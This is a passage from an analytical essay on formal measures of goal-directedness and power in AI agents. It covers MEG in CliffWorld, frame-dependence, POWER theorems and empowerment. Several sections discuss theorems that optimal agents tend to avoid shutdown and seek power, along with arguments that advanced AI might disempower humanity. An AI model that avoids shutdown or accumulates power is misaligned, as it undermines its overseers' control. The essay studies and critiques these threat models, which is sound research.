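MEG is the highest score that any of the utility functions tried gives, so trying more of them can raise it but never lower it. This makes it easy to explain behaviour after the fact. Yudkowsky illustrates the same difficulty with thirty coin flips. Any sequence looks highly optimized if the observer may suppose that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that the observer must use some of the evidence to identify the preferences, and only the rest counts as evidence of a mind.

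MacDermott and colleagues deal with this mainly by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. For the mouse with four end rooms, a simple penalty would be ln 4 nats, the information needed to name one room out of four. On a single run, this cancels the mouse's score of 1.39. If the mouse goes to the same room on ten runs, the evaluator subtracts the penalty only once, and 12.5 of the 13.9 nats remain. The penalty removes most of the benefit of adding rooms when the test is short, but a system that keeps returning to the same place can still build up a high score.

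### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. The squares between them on the top row are a cliff. On each move, there is a 30 per cent chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The agent gets +10 for each step it spends on the goal square, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step anywhere else.

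One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The known-utility score used the true rewards. The unknown-utility score used a small neural network to search over utility functions of the state.

| Squares in the goal | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
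| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Adding a second goal square cuts the known-utility score by more than 40 per cent, even though every policy in the table is optimal for its rewards. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

The unknown-utility score barely changes with the size of the goal the evaluator sets. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when there are others, so its behavior looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal, which fewer policies would achieve. The same happens at a junction with cheese in eight of sixteen arms. A mouse that always picks the same piece scores 0.69 nats for wanting cheese in general, but its unknown-utility score is 2.77, for wanting that piece. If it picked among the eight at random, both scores would be 0.69.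 The unknown-utility score can therefore be high when the mouse picks a piece only because it is convenient.

The known-utility score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four, which the explanation about easier goals doesn't predict. This may be because a perfect policy's score depends on how many policies are exactly optimal, and an additional reward can break a tie. For example, suppose a mouse takes two turns to reach one of four rooms, and the rooms at the end of "left, left" and "right, right" contain cheese. Both routes are equally good, so a perfect mouse scores 0.69 nats. If the evaluator adds a piece of cheese halfway along the left route, "left, left" becomes the only best route and the score rises to 1.39.

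The search may also have contributed. For an optimal policy, the best β is infinite, so gradient ascent approaches the true score but never reaches it. If the search stopped at different distances from the true score for different goals, small differences between the scores might not be real. The paper doesn't give enough detail to separate the two explanations.

With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3 nats, lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. If the network can represent the true rewards, the exact unknown-utility score must be at least as high as the known-utility score, because the true rewards are among the functions considered. The search found a lower score because it gives only a lower bound on the exact one. In this case, an evaluator could report 37.8 for both. The 3.5-nat shortfall also gives a rough idea of how much the search may have missed for the larger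 goals, where no such check is available.

### What the CliffWorld numbers leave out

To compare these scores with those from another environment, an evaluator would need to know the maximum possible score, which depends on the number of moves. MacDermott and colleagues don't give the length of a run or the logarithm they used for CliffWorld in the paper, and they refer readers to their code for such settings. Their mouse example uses natural logarithms, so the scores are probably in nats.

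The experiment's algorithm was adapted from imitation, a software library whose documentation shows how much the length of a run can vary. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* runs a CliffWorld seven squares wide for 40 steps, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* sets up the same grid for eight. With four actions, the highest possible scores are 55.5 and 11.1 nats. The optimal policy in the experiment scored 37.8 nats, which requires a run of at least 28 steps. That score would be 97 per cent of the maximum for 28 steps, but only 68 per cent for 40.

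The imitation tutorial also shows why the type of utility function matters. It tries to recover the rewards in CliffWorld from the behaviour of an expert policy that averages 325 points per run. When the learned reward had to be a linear function of the agent's position, the resulting policy averaged only 116. When the reward was a small neural network, the policy averaged 325, matching the expert almost exactly. An evaluator who considered only linear utility functions would therefore probably underestimate the expert's goal-directedness.

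Even the successful network learned rewards quite different from the true ones. It assigned the square below the goal almost as much reward as the goal itself, because the wind would eventually blow the agent up into the goal. The learned and true rewards led the agent to spend its time in nearly the same places, so behaviour alone couldn't show how large the goal was. An evaluator shouldn't treat the highest-scoring utility function as a description of the system's actual goal.

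### Mistakes in CliffWorld

In their other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had the policy pick a random action on some share of its moves.

| Moves picked at random | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
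| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores correctly fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random. The tiny rise in the known-utility score at 90 per cent may be a search error. It could also be real, because MEG also counts doing worse than random as evidence of goal-directedness. A policy that moves mostly at random but drifts to the right may spend more time on the cliff than a completely random one.

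The gap between the two scores when 10 per cent of moves are random is much harder to explain. If one action in four is right, a policy that picks at random on a tenth of its moves is right 92.5 per cent of the time. In a single decision, this lowers MEG by a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.04 nats. The unknown-utility score also falls by about a quarter, from 34.3 with one goal square and no random moves to 26.1, but the known-utility score falls by 94 per cent, from 37.8 to 2.4.

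Lost reward probably accounts for only part of this drop, because an agent in CliffWorld can recover from some mistakes. In the imitation tutorial, all 128 of the expert's runs lasted the full 40 steps, and an agent that leaves the goal can return and keep collecting 10 points per step. A drop this steep would make sense if one wrong move ruined the whole run. In a 40-move task that rewarded only a perfect sequence, this policy would score 2.3 nats. The search for β may have stopped too early, or the two experiments may have used different settings. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 2.4 is poor evidence of how quickly mistakes lower MEG.

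### A long way round to the blue balloon

A distant goal can make a clumsy system look strongly goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues tested the 66-step route to the blue balloon, which could be reached in 36 steps. The agent explanation had a negative log probability of 72.0 and the device explanation 83.5. The difference of 11.5 nats means the behaviour was about 100,000 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. They say the difficulty of reaching the balloon made up for the detour.

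The detour is less damaging than it sounds. Each wrong move in a grid takes the system one step further from the goal and needs another step to undo. If the system never bumped into a wall, only 15 of its 66 moves were wrong, so it moved closer to the balloon 77 per cent of the time. An explanation in which the system chose at random among four moves would have scored 91.5 nats over the 66 steps. The device explanation improved on that by 8.0 nats and the agent explanation by 19.5.

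The distance to the goal affects the score because a longer walk gives the observer more moves to judge. Suppose each step has a single best move and there are four possible goals, as in Orseau and colleagues' list. If a system takes 22 steps to reach a balloon 12 steps away, the agent explanation beats random choice by 10.3 nats. If it takes 66 steps to reach one 36 steps away, the margin is 36.2 nats, although both systems walk 83 per cent further than necessary. Moving the balloon further away would therefore inflate the evidence for an agent without making the system any more efficient.

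Adding possible goals to the list has the opposite effect, because this method spreads its initial probability over all of them. If the evaluator replaced the four balloons with 400 squares as possible goals, the blue balloon's share would fall from a quarter to one in 400. This would weaken the agent explanation by up to 4.6 nats, leaving a margin of at least 6.9 nats in favour of an agent. On unknown-utility MEG, the same extension of the list could only have raised the score.

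## Can a score be independent of the evaluator's model?

An evaluator chooses the actions, the noise, the reachable states and the list of possible goals, and any of these choices can change the score. Corrections can remove some of these effects. For example, merging duplicate buttons removes their effect on MEG. But two recent papers argue that no correction could make the score fully independent of the evaluator's choices, because a system has a degree of goal-directedness only relative to someone's model of it.

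### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that any measurement of it is relative to a reference frame. They take four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work in philosophy, and argue that for each one an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets it.

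| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Where the system ends | A stick may or may not count as part of the person using it |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include in the model | A wall falls over because a wrecking ball hits it, while a bird flaps its own wings |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 °C could have the goal of setting 20 °C |
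| It adapts its actions to that goal | Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule gives different responses to different situations, but always the same response to the same one |

Agency requires all four, so if any of them depends on the observer's choices, agency does too.

We can test the claim about boundaries on the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time. Abel and colleagues give the example of a learning program whose boundary could include or exclude its random number generator. Suppose the mouse makes mistakes because a generator in its head sends it the wrong way on one trip in five. If the generator is part of the mouse, the mouse has a random policy and a MEG of 0.19 nats. If the generator is part of the environment, the mouse follows a fixed rule but still gets the cheese on 80 per cent of its trips, and the score is still 0.19 because MEG depends only on expected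 utility. The score rises to 0.69 only if the evaluator adds the generator's output to the target variables, because a utility function can then reward the mouse for going exactly where the generator sends it.

Moving the boundary out to the mouse's feet changes the score. On a floor where the mouse slips on half its trips, its MEG is 0.19 if the slipping is attributed to the environment and 0.05 if it is attributed to the mouse. This example supports Abel and colleagues, who claim only that important quantities *can* change with the boundary. Some boundary changes leave the score the same, and an evaluator can work out which ones.

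### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion through several cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, since it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. Random and optimal behaviour are also the same when a stone, which can't move, replaces the mouse, and when a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

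MEG is zero in all three cases, because it is always zero for a utility that the system cannot affect. The stone scores zero whether the evaluator gives it a single action, "stay", or two actions that do nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this result may settle the case of the stone, but they think the black hole's score depends on how the evaluator models it. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for cases where there is no causal path from the decision to the utility, and an evaluator could draw such a path for the black hole, from the mouse's move to its position to its utility. The score would still be zero, because the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, which remains true. The score does depend on the model, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, if the evaluator doesn't know the goal and records the side from which the mouse enters. A mouse that always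 enters from the left then scores 0.69.

They also object to reading a zero as "not goal-directed". With no cheese in the grid, zero is the highest score any behaviour could get, so a mouse that loves cheese and one that is indifferent to it both score zero. The zero-influence result doesn't support that reading, because it guarantees a zero whatever the mouse is like.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases, since it compares a system with the best it could do given its capabilities. But the stone's best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. This is arguably better than a score of zero, which could be mistaken for a finding about the stone.

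### Which cheese, and whose?

The zero-influence result doesn't apply to Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases, in which the mouse can affect the outcome. One problem is how specific the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how an evaluator could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

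If the only cheese at the sixteen-armed junction is cheddar, a mouse that always finds it scores 2.77 nats both for wanting cheese and for wanting cheddar. The evaluator can separate these goals by putting brie in another arm. A mouse that still always takes the cheddar then scores 2.77 for cheddar and 2.08 for cheese, while one that picks between the two at random scores 0.73 for cheddar and 2.08 for cheese. An evaluator can separate any given pair of broader and narrower goals this way, by building an environment where some outcome satisfies only the broader one. No finite set of environments can separate all such pairs, because a goal can always be narrowed by adding another condition.

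In the last case, two mice look for the same cheese. Each can smell it and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. If they are competing and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy then depends on the other's. Game theorists can break such a problem into smaller games and solve each in turn, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is computationally intractable to model when agents influence each other.

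An evaluator can avoid much of this by holding the rival's policy fixed and treating the rival as part of the environment. The score then depends on that policy. If the rival beats our mouse to the cheese on a random half of the trips, every choice is worth half as much, β doubles, and MEG stays at 0.19. If the rival always gets there first, MEG is zero. This approach fails if the rival learns, because calculating MEG involves running other policies, and the rival would adjust to each of them. Still, a quantity can have a definite value even if it is hard to calculate, so the two-mouse example is better evidence that measurement is difficult than that it can't be objective.

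### The score as evidence

MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of these cases. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. They also say that MEG depends heavily on which variables are chosen, and that it can be misleadingly low if a system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

Suppose the corridor also has a bowl of water, which is at the same end as the cheese on 80 per cent of trips. One mouse always goes to the water and ignores the cheese. Another goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time and ignores the water.

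| Target variables | MEG, water-seeker | MEG, cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.37 |

An evaluator who recorded only the cheese would rank the cheese-seeker first and see the water-seeker as a slightly careless cheese-seeker. Recording both variables would reverse the ranking, even though neither mouse had changed.

The same defence applies to MacDermott and colleagues' caveats about how finely variables are defined and about nearly identical policies that visit different states. Recording which arm the mouse entered can provide more evidence than recording only whether it got the cheese. A mouse that spends its time where there is no cheese has little opportunity to show what it wants.

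But this defence makes low scores much less useful to someone checking an AI system for unwanted goals. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator measured the right variables in an environment where pursuing such a goal would have raised the score.

### Changing the environment on purpose

The evaluator can tell the two mice apart by always putting the water at the opposite end from the cheese. The water-seeker then never gets the cheese, while the cheese-seeker still gets it 90 per cent of the time. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the test conditions only. A *distribution shift*, a change in how often different situations occur, can reveal that the goal was a poor description of the system.

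*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

The main example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the opposite way from its choice 25 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese on 70 per cent of trips, and choosing left on 30 per cent. The experimenter then makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gets the cheese on 70 per cent of trips, and choosing right on 30 per cent. The mouse will switch to left if it wants cheese, but not if it turns right out of habit.

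Recalculating MEG after the change would not reveal the habit. A mouse that still turns right has the worst possible policy, which scores 0.69 nats, the same as the best. The evaluator has to keep the original test's prediction, that the mouse seeks cheese rather than avoids it, and check whether that prediction still holds.

Kenton and colleagues also use interventions to distinguish a goal from a means to it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice because its own position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop responding to the ice.

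This test still depends on the evaluator's model. If the model omits the variable that is the system's actual goal, the method labels that variable's causes as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the choice of variables a frame. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them.

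Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the evaluator draws the system's boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained policy that can no longer learn and the training process that produced it.

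An evaluator with enough control over the environment can learn a great deal about a system's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. In a single environment, many different rewards can explain the same optimal policy. They prove that an experimenter who can choose any transitions can eliminate this ambiguity with a small number of environments.

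Suppose a mouse likes one room best and another least, and the evaluator wants to know how much it likes a third. The evaluator repeatedly offers a choice between the third room and a gamble on the other two, adjusting the odds based on which the mouse picks. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The experiment is informative because the environment affects what the mouse does, so a score that never responded to the environment would be useless for this purpose.

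An observer still can't distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because both lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh consider this a mere difference in units. The observer also can't rule out a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The result depends on strong assumptions too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists them: the observer can see everything relevant and design the environments, and the system maximises its utility perfectly, including in environments it hasn't met before.

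### What behaviour leaves open

When the mouse on ice keeps turning right, it may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed that the ice has changed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much uncertainty such hidden beliefs can cause in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They show that even if the system maximises a utility the observer can measure, and the system knows the effects of its actions in the original environment, the observer may not be able to predict what it will do in a new one.

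In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on blood pressure. The observer wants to know what the AI will choose for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two models of the world can agree on everything observed so far but differ on these patients. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of them and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The AI could believe either model, so the observer can't tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

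Without evidence from its past behaviour, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The behaviour narrows that range to −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision after a known change like this one. Loosely, the condition is easier to satisfy if the new situation was already common in the original environment. The range narrows further if the observed system has learned the effects of its actions in several environments. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing and the range is −1 to 1 again.

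These theorems show why a failed prediction after a shift is ambiguous. An evaluator who saw the AI choose treatment 0 might conclude that it had some other goal, when it was only working from the second model. The theorems concern predictions for a system whose utility is known, so they don't show that goals are impossible to infer. Prediction is even harder when the goal is unknown. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health instead of the measured one, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour again places no limits on predictions.

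### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues show convincingly that agency, like speed, is relative. A passenger's speed might be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. A speed is meaningless without a reference point, but neither figure is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues also say that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary", and their case for this is much weaker. They offer a philosophical argument, and acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof.

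Part of Abel and colleagues' argument is that some goal fits every system, since a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. But a goal that fits any behaviour doesn't help predict what a system will do, as with Dennett's lectern, and MEG for a constant utility is always zero. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could choose frames for their predictive or explanatory power, which would make some frames better than others.

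Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, provide a test of this. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. They changed how much individual citizens liked pollution, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. Under median voting, the predictions had 89 per cent less error than assuming that pollution would stay the same. Under a system that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, they had 95 per cent less. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9 per cent higher. Random outcomes are hard to predict under any description, which may explain part of this failure. Still, the same choice to treat each country as an agent improved predictions under two voting systems but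 not the third, and the difference came from how the countries made decisions, not from the observer's preferences.

Evaluators can check other choices too. In Everitt and colleagues' method, a score above 1 means the evaluator has misjudged the system's capabilities. Kenton and colleagues require that an experimenter can measure and change every variable, and that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. An evaluator who listed "got the cheese" and "missed the cheese" as separate variables would break the second requirement.

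More than one frame can pass these checks. The thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are both reasonable systems to study, but only one is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that several interpretations of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They accept goal-directedness measures as practical tools if researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

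Their own proposal is to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have particular goals. But somebody still has to design the simulation. A mouse that keeps trying a locked door looks persistent if the room has other exits, but if that door is the only one, the mouse may have nothing else to do.

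## Are formal measures of power equally sensitive?

A mouse in a room whose only door is locked can do very little, whatever it wants. Some researchers measure how much an agent could achieve from a given position. The two main measures are POWER, which averages over many possible goals, and empowerment, which depends on how many different outcomes the agent can cause. Both must depend on the environment, because neither is based on what the agent actually does. But they don't respond to the same features of the environment as MEG.

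### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They take many reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent would do from a state s under each one, and average the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, V\*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from s onwards under R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

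Their main example is a small environment in which an agent starts in a hallway and can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right. It can't leave a room once inside. Each room has two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and must return there immediately after each visit to the other.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 0.5, the average of a single reward. A place in the right-hand room has a POWER of 0.67, the average of the higher of two rewards. In the left-hand room, the place where the agent can stay has a POWER close to 0.67 when γ is near 0, meaning the agent cares almost entirely about its next step. Its POWER falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the other place's reward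 only every second step.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards as well as the layout. For example, if only shutdown is rewarded, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that hold for most ways of assigning a set of rewards to states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and a piece of fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favour staying alive.

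The first theorem compares the options available from two states. An option here is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. State s contains a copy of the options at s′ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful option at s′ into an option at s. If it does, then at least as many reward assignments give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more POWER than s, whatever the discount factor. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room's options, and both rooms contain a copy of the shutdown state's only option.

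A second theorem concerns actions. If the options after going right contain a copy of those after going left, then going right tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. Each conclusion has its own condition about which states the agent can reach:

- For going right to lead to more POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the hallway after going left.
- For going right to be optimal, the agent must be unable to reach the states that lie beyond either action except by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, in the hallway.

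The example satisfies both conditions, but a door from the left-hand room back to the hallway would violate them. Such doors also reduce differences in POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can always move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. An evaluator could therefore almost eliminate the difference in POWER between two positions by letting the agent step back and forth between them.

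The conditions are less strict if the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, because then only the states it keeps visiting matter. Shutdown is often a state in which the agent would stay forever. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents maximising average reward, most reward assignments favour avoiding any particular state of this kind, provided the agent has others to choose from.

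"Most" in these theorems means at least half. Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three quarters for avoiding shutdown in the hallway example. The agent has three other places where it can stay indefinitely, so for each assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards gives three others that make avoiding it better. With n such places, the share is at least n/(n + 1). They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man. The bound applies to which choice is optimal, not to how much POWER a state has.

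They also show that the agent needn't be optimal. The same tendency holds for agents that accept any good enough outcome, soft-optimal agents, agents that always choose the worst outcome, and agents that choose at random. If shutdown is one of four end states, an agent that picks among them at random will avoid it three times out of four. Avoiding shutdown is therefore weak evidence that a system has a goal.

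The theorem applies only if the agent can find the alternatives. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and the swords, torches and amulets are all in other rooms. If the four kinds of item have different positive values and a player can reach them all, at least three times as many assignments of those values favour leaving the first room as staying. But the learning system DQN never reaches the key, so it behaves the same whatever the items are worth, and the theorem doesn't apply to it even though the game is the same.

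### Dreamland

Some writers use these theorems to argue that advanced AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three objections.

The first is that the theorems suggest only that agents will avoid shutdown, which is very different from wanting control over everyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad adds that having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

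His second objection is about how the environment represents shutdown. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so the theorem now implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Either agents would tend to enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would realise that these states are all much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer plausible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state.

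Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and a room with three places to stay, and each of the four has an independent random reward. Shutdown is best for 25 per cent of reward functions. If thirty dream states replace shutdown, the best place is in Dreamland for 30 of every 33 reward functions, or 91 per cent. If the agent values all thirty equally, the figure returns to 25 per cent. The result therefore depends on how many states the designer lists and on whether the agent could value each one differently.

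The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and the other ways of assigning those values to states may tell us little about it. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways of rearranging those numbers make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing and moral understanding weren't equally likely to produce every arrangement, so this doesn't show that he nearly became a criminal. Training might likewise make some values much more likely than others.

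Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that some assignments are more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli treat the rearrangements more concretely, as different settings of a training process that developers could redirect from one outcome to another. But their theorem still gives every setting equal weight, so it doesn't establish how often developers would choose the settings that lead to power-seeking. These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they show that using it to make forecasts requires evidence about training, which the layout of the environment can't supply.

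### Empowerment

Empowerment leaves rewards out altogether. It is the most information that an agent's action can carry about what the agent observes afterwards:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a)/p(o)]

Here p(a) is the probability of taking action a, p(o | a) is the probability of then observing o, and p(o) is the overall probability of observing o. The sum measures how much someone learns about the action by seeing the outcome. Empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

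If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. The mouse has 1 bit in the corridor, 4 bits at the sixteen-armed junction and 0 bits if it ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

The evaluator also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary and that in some environments the result never converges as the number of steps grows. Suppose the mouse has to return to the centre of the junction after each visit to an arm. After one step it can be in any of sixteen places, which gives 4 bits. After two steps it can only be back at the centre, which gives 0. The value alternates between 4 and 0 as the evaluator looks further ahead. By contrast, POWER at the centre converges to 0.72 as γ approaches 1, which is halfway between the average reward for being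 at the centre and the average reward for the best arm.

Empowerment also ignores what happens before the final step. Suppose the mouse passes through one of two rooms and then reaches one of two exits. In one building, both rooms lead to both exits. In another, each room leads only to its own exit. Empowerment two steps ahead is 1 bit in both buildings. But a mouse that wants a particular room and a particular exit can always have both in the first building and not always in the second, and POWER reflects this difference.

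### The two measures compared

Suppose an agent can choose any of n end states, remains permanently in the one it chooses, and doesn't discount future rewards. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is the expected value of the highest reward, which is n/(n + 1). Empowerment is log₂ n.

| End states | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
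| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 2, with a 25% chance of getting the wrong one | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Going from one end state to two raises POWER by 0.17, while going from sixteen to thirty-two raises it by only 0.03. Each doubling adds one bit of empowerment, so an evaluator who used empowerment would see a large difference between two environments that both have many end states and nearly equal POWER.

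In the last row, the corridor floor makes the mouse slip on half its trips. The better end state is worth 0.67 on average and the worse one 0.33, so POWER is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.58, halfway between its values for one end state and for two. Empowerment falls by 81 per cent, because an observer who sees where the mouse ended up can tell little about which way it chose to go. The mouse's own MEG stays at 0.19 nats if the evaluator records its choices.

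The three measures diverge further if the mouse's choice affects only one trip in a hundred. POWER is then 0.502, barely above its value for a single end state, and empowerment is 0.00007 bits, but MEG is still 0.19 nats.

Noise can also make the theorems inapplicable. Turner and colleagues point out that irregular randomness makes it hard for one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. For instance, two slippery places don't contain a copy of a shutdown state that the agent is certain to stay in. If rewards were drawn uniformly at random, the slippery places would be better than shutdown 58 per cent of the time, but the theorem couldn't be used to prove this.

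POWER and empowerment don't change if the evaluator adds buttons that duplicate existing ones. In the box with one cheese button and fifteen useless ones, POWER is 0.67 and empowerment is 1 bit, the same as with two buttons. But the fourteen extra buttons raise a perfect mouse's MEG from 1 bit to 4 bits.

Ignoring the number of buttons can be a weakness, though. Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They describe an environment with two rooms and an astronomical number of actions. In the first room, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to a third end state, another to a fourth and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and no discounting, the second room has more POWER, at 0.75 against 0.67. But an agent that had to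 learn by trial and error would almost never find the two special actions, so in practice the second room would give it only 0.5.

For such cases, they define a version of POWER that uses the best policies the agent knows. At the start of this environment, its value is 0.5 for an agent that acts at random, 0.75 for one that can reach three of the end states and 0.83 for one that can reach all five. This version is more realistic, but it depends on the agent's abilities as well as the environment.

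### Empowerment as a measure of agency

Some researchers use empowerment to measure how much agency a system has. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, do this for an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that tells it where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped and keeps seeing the same thing.

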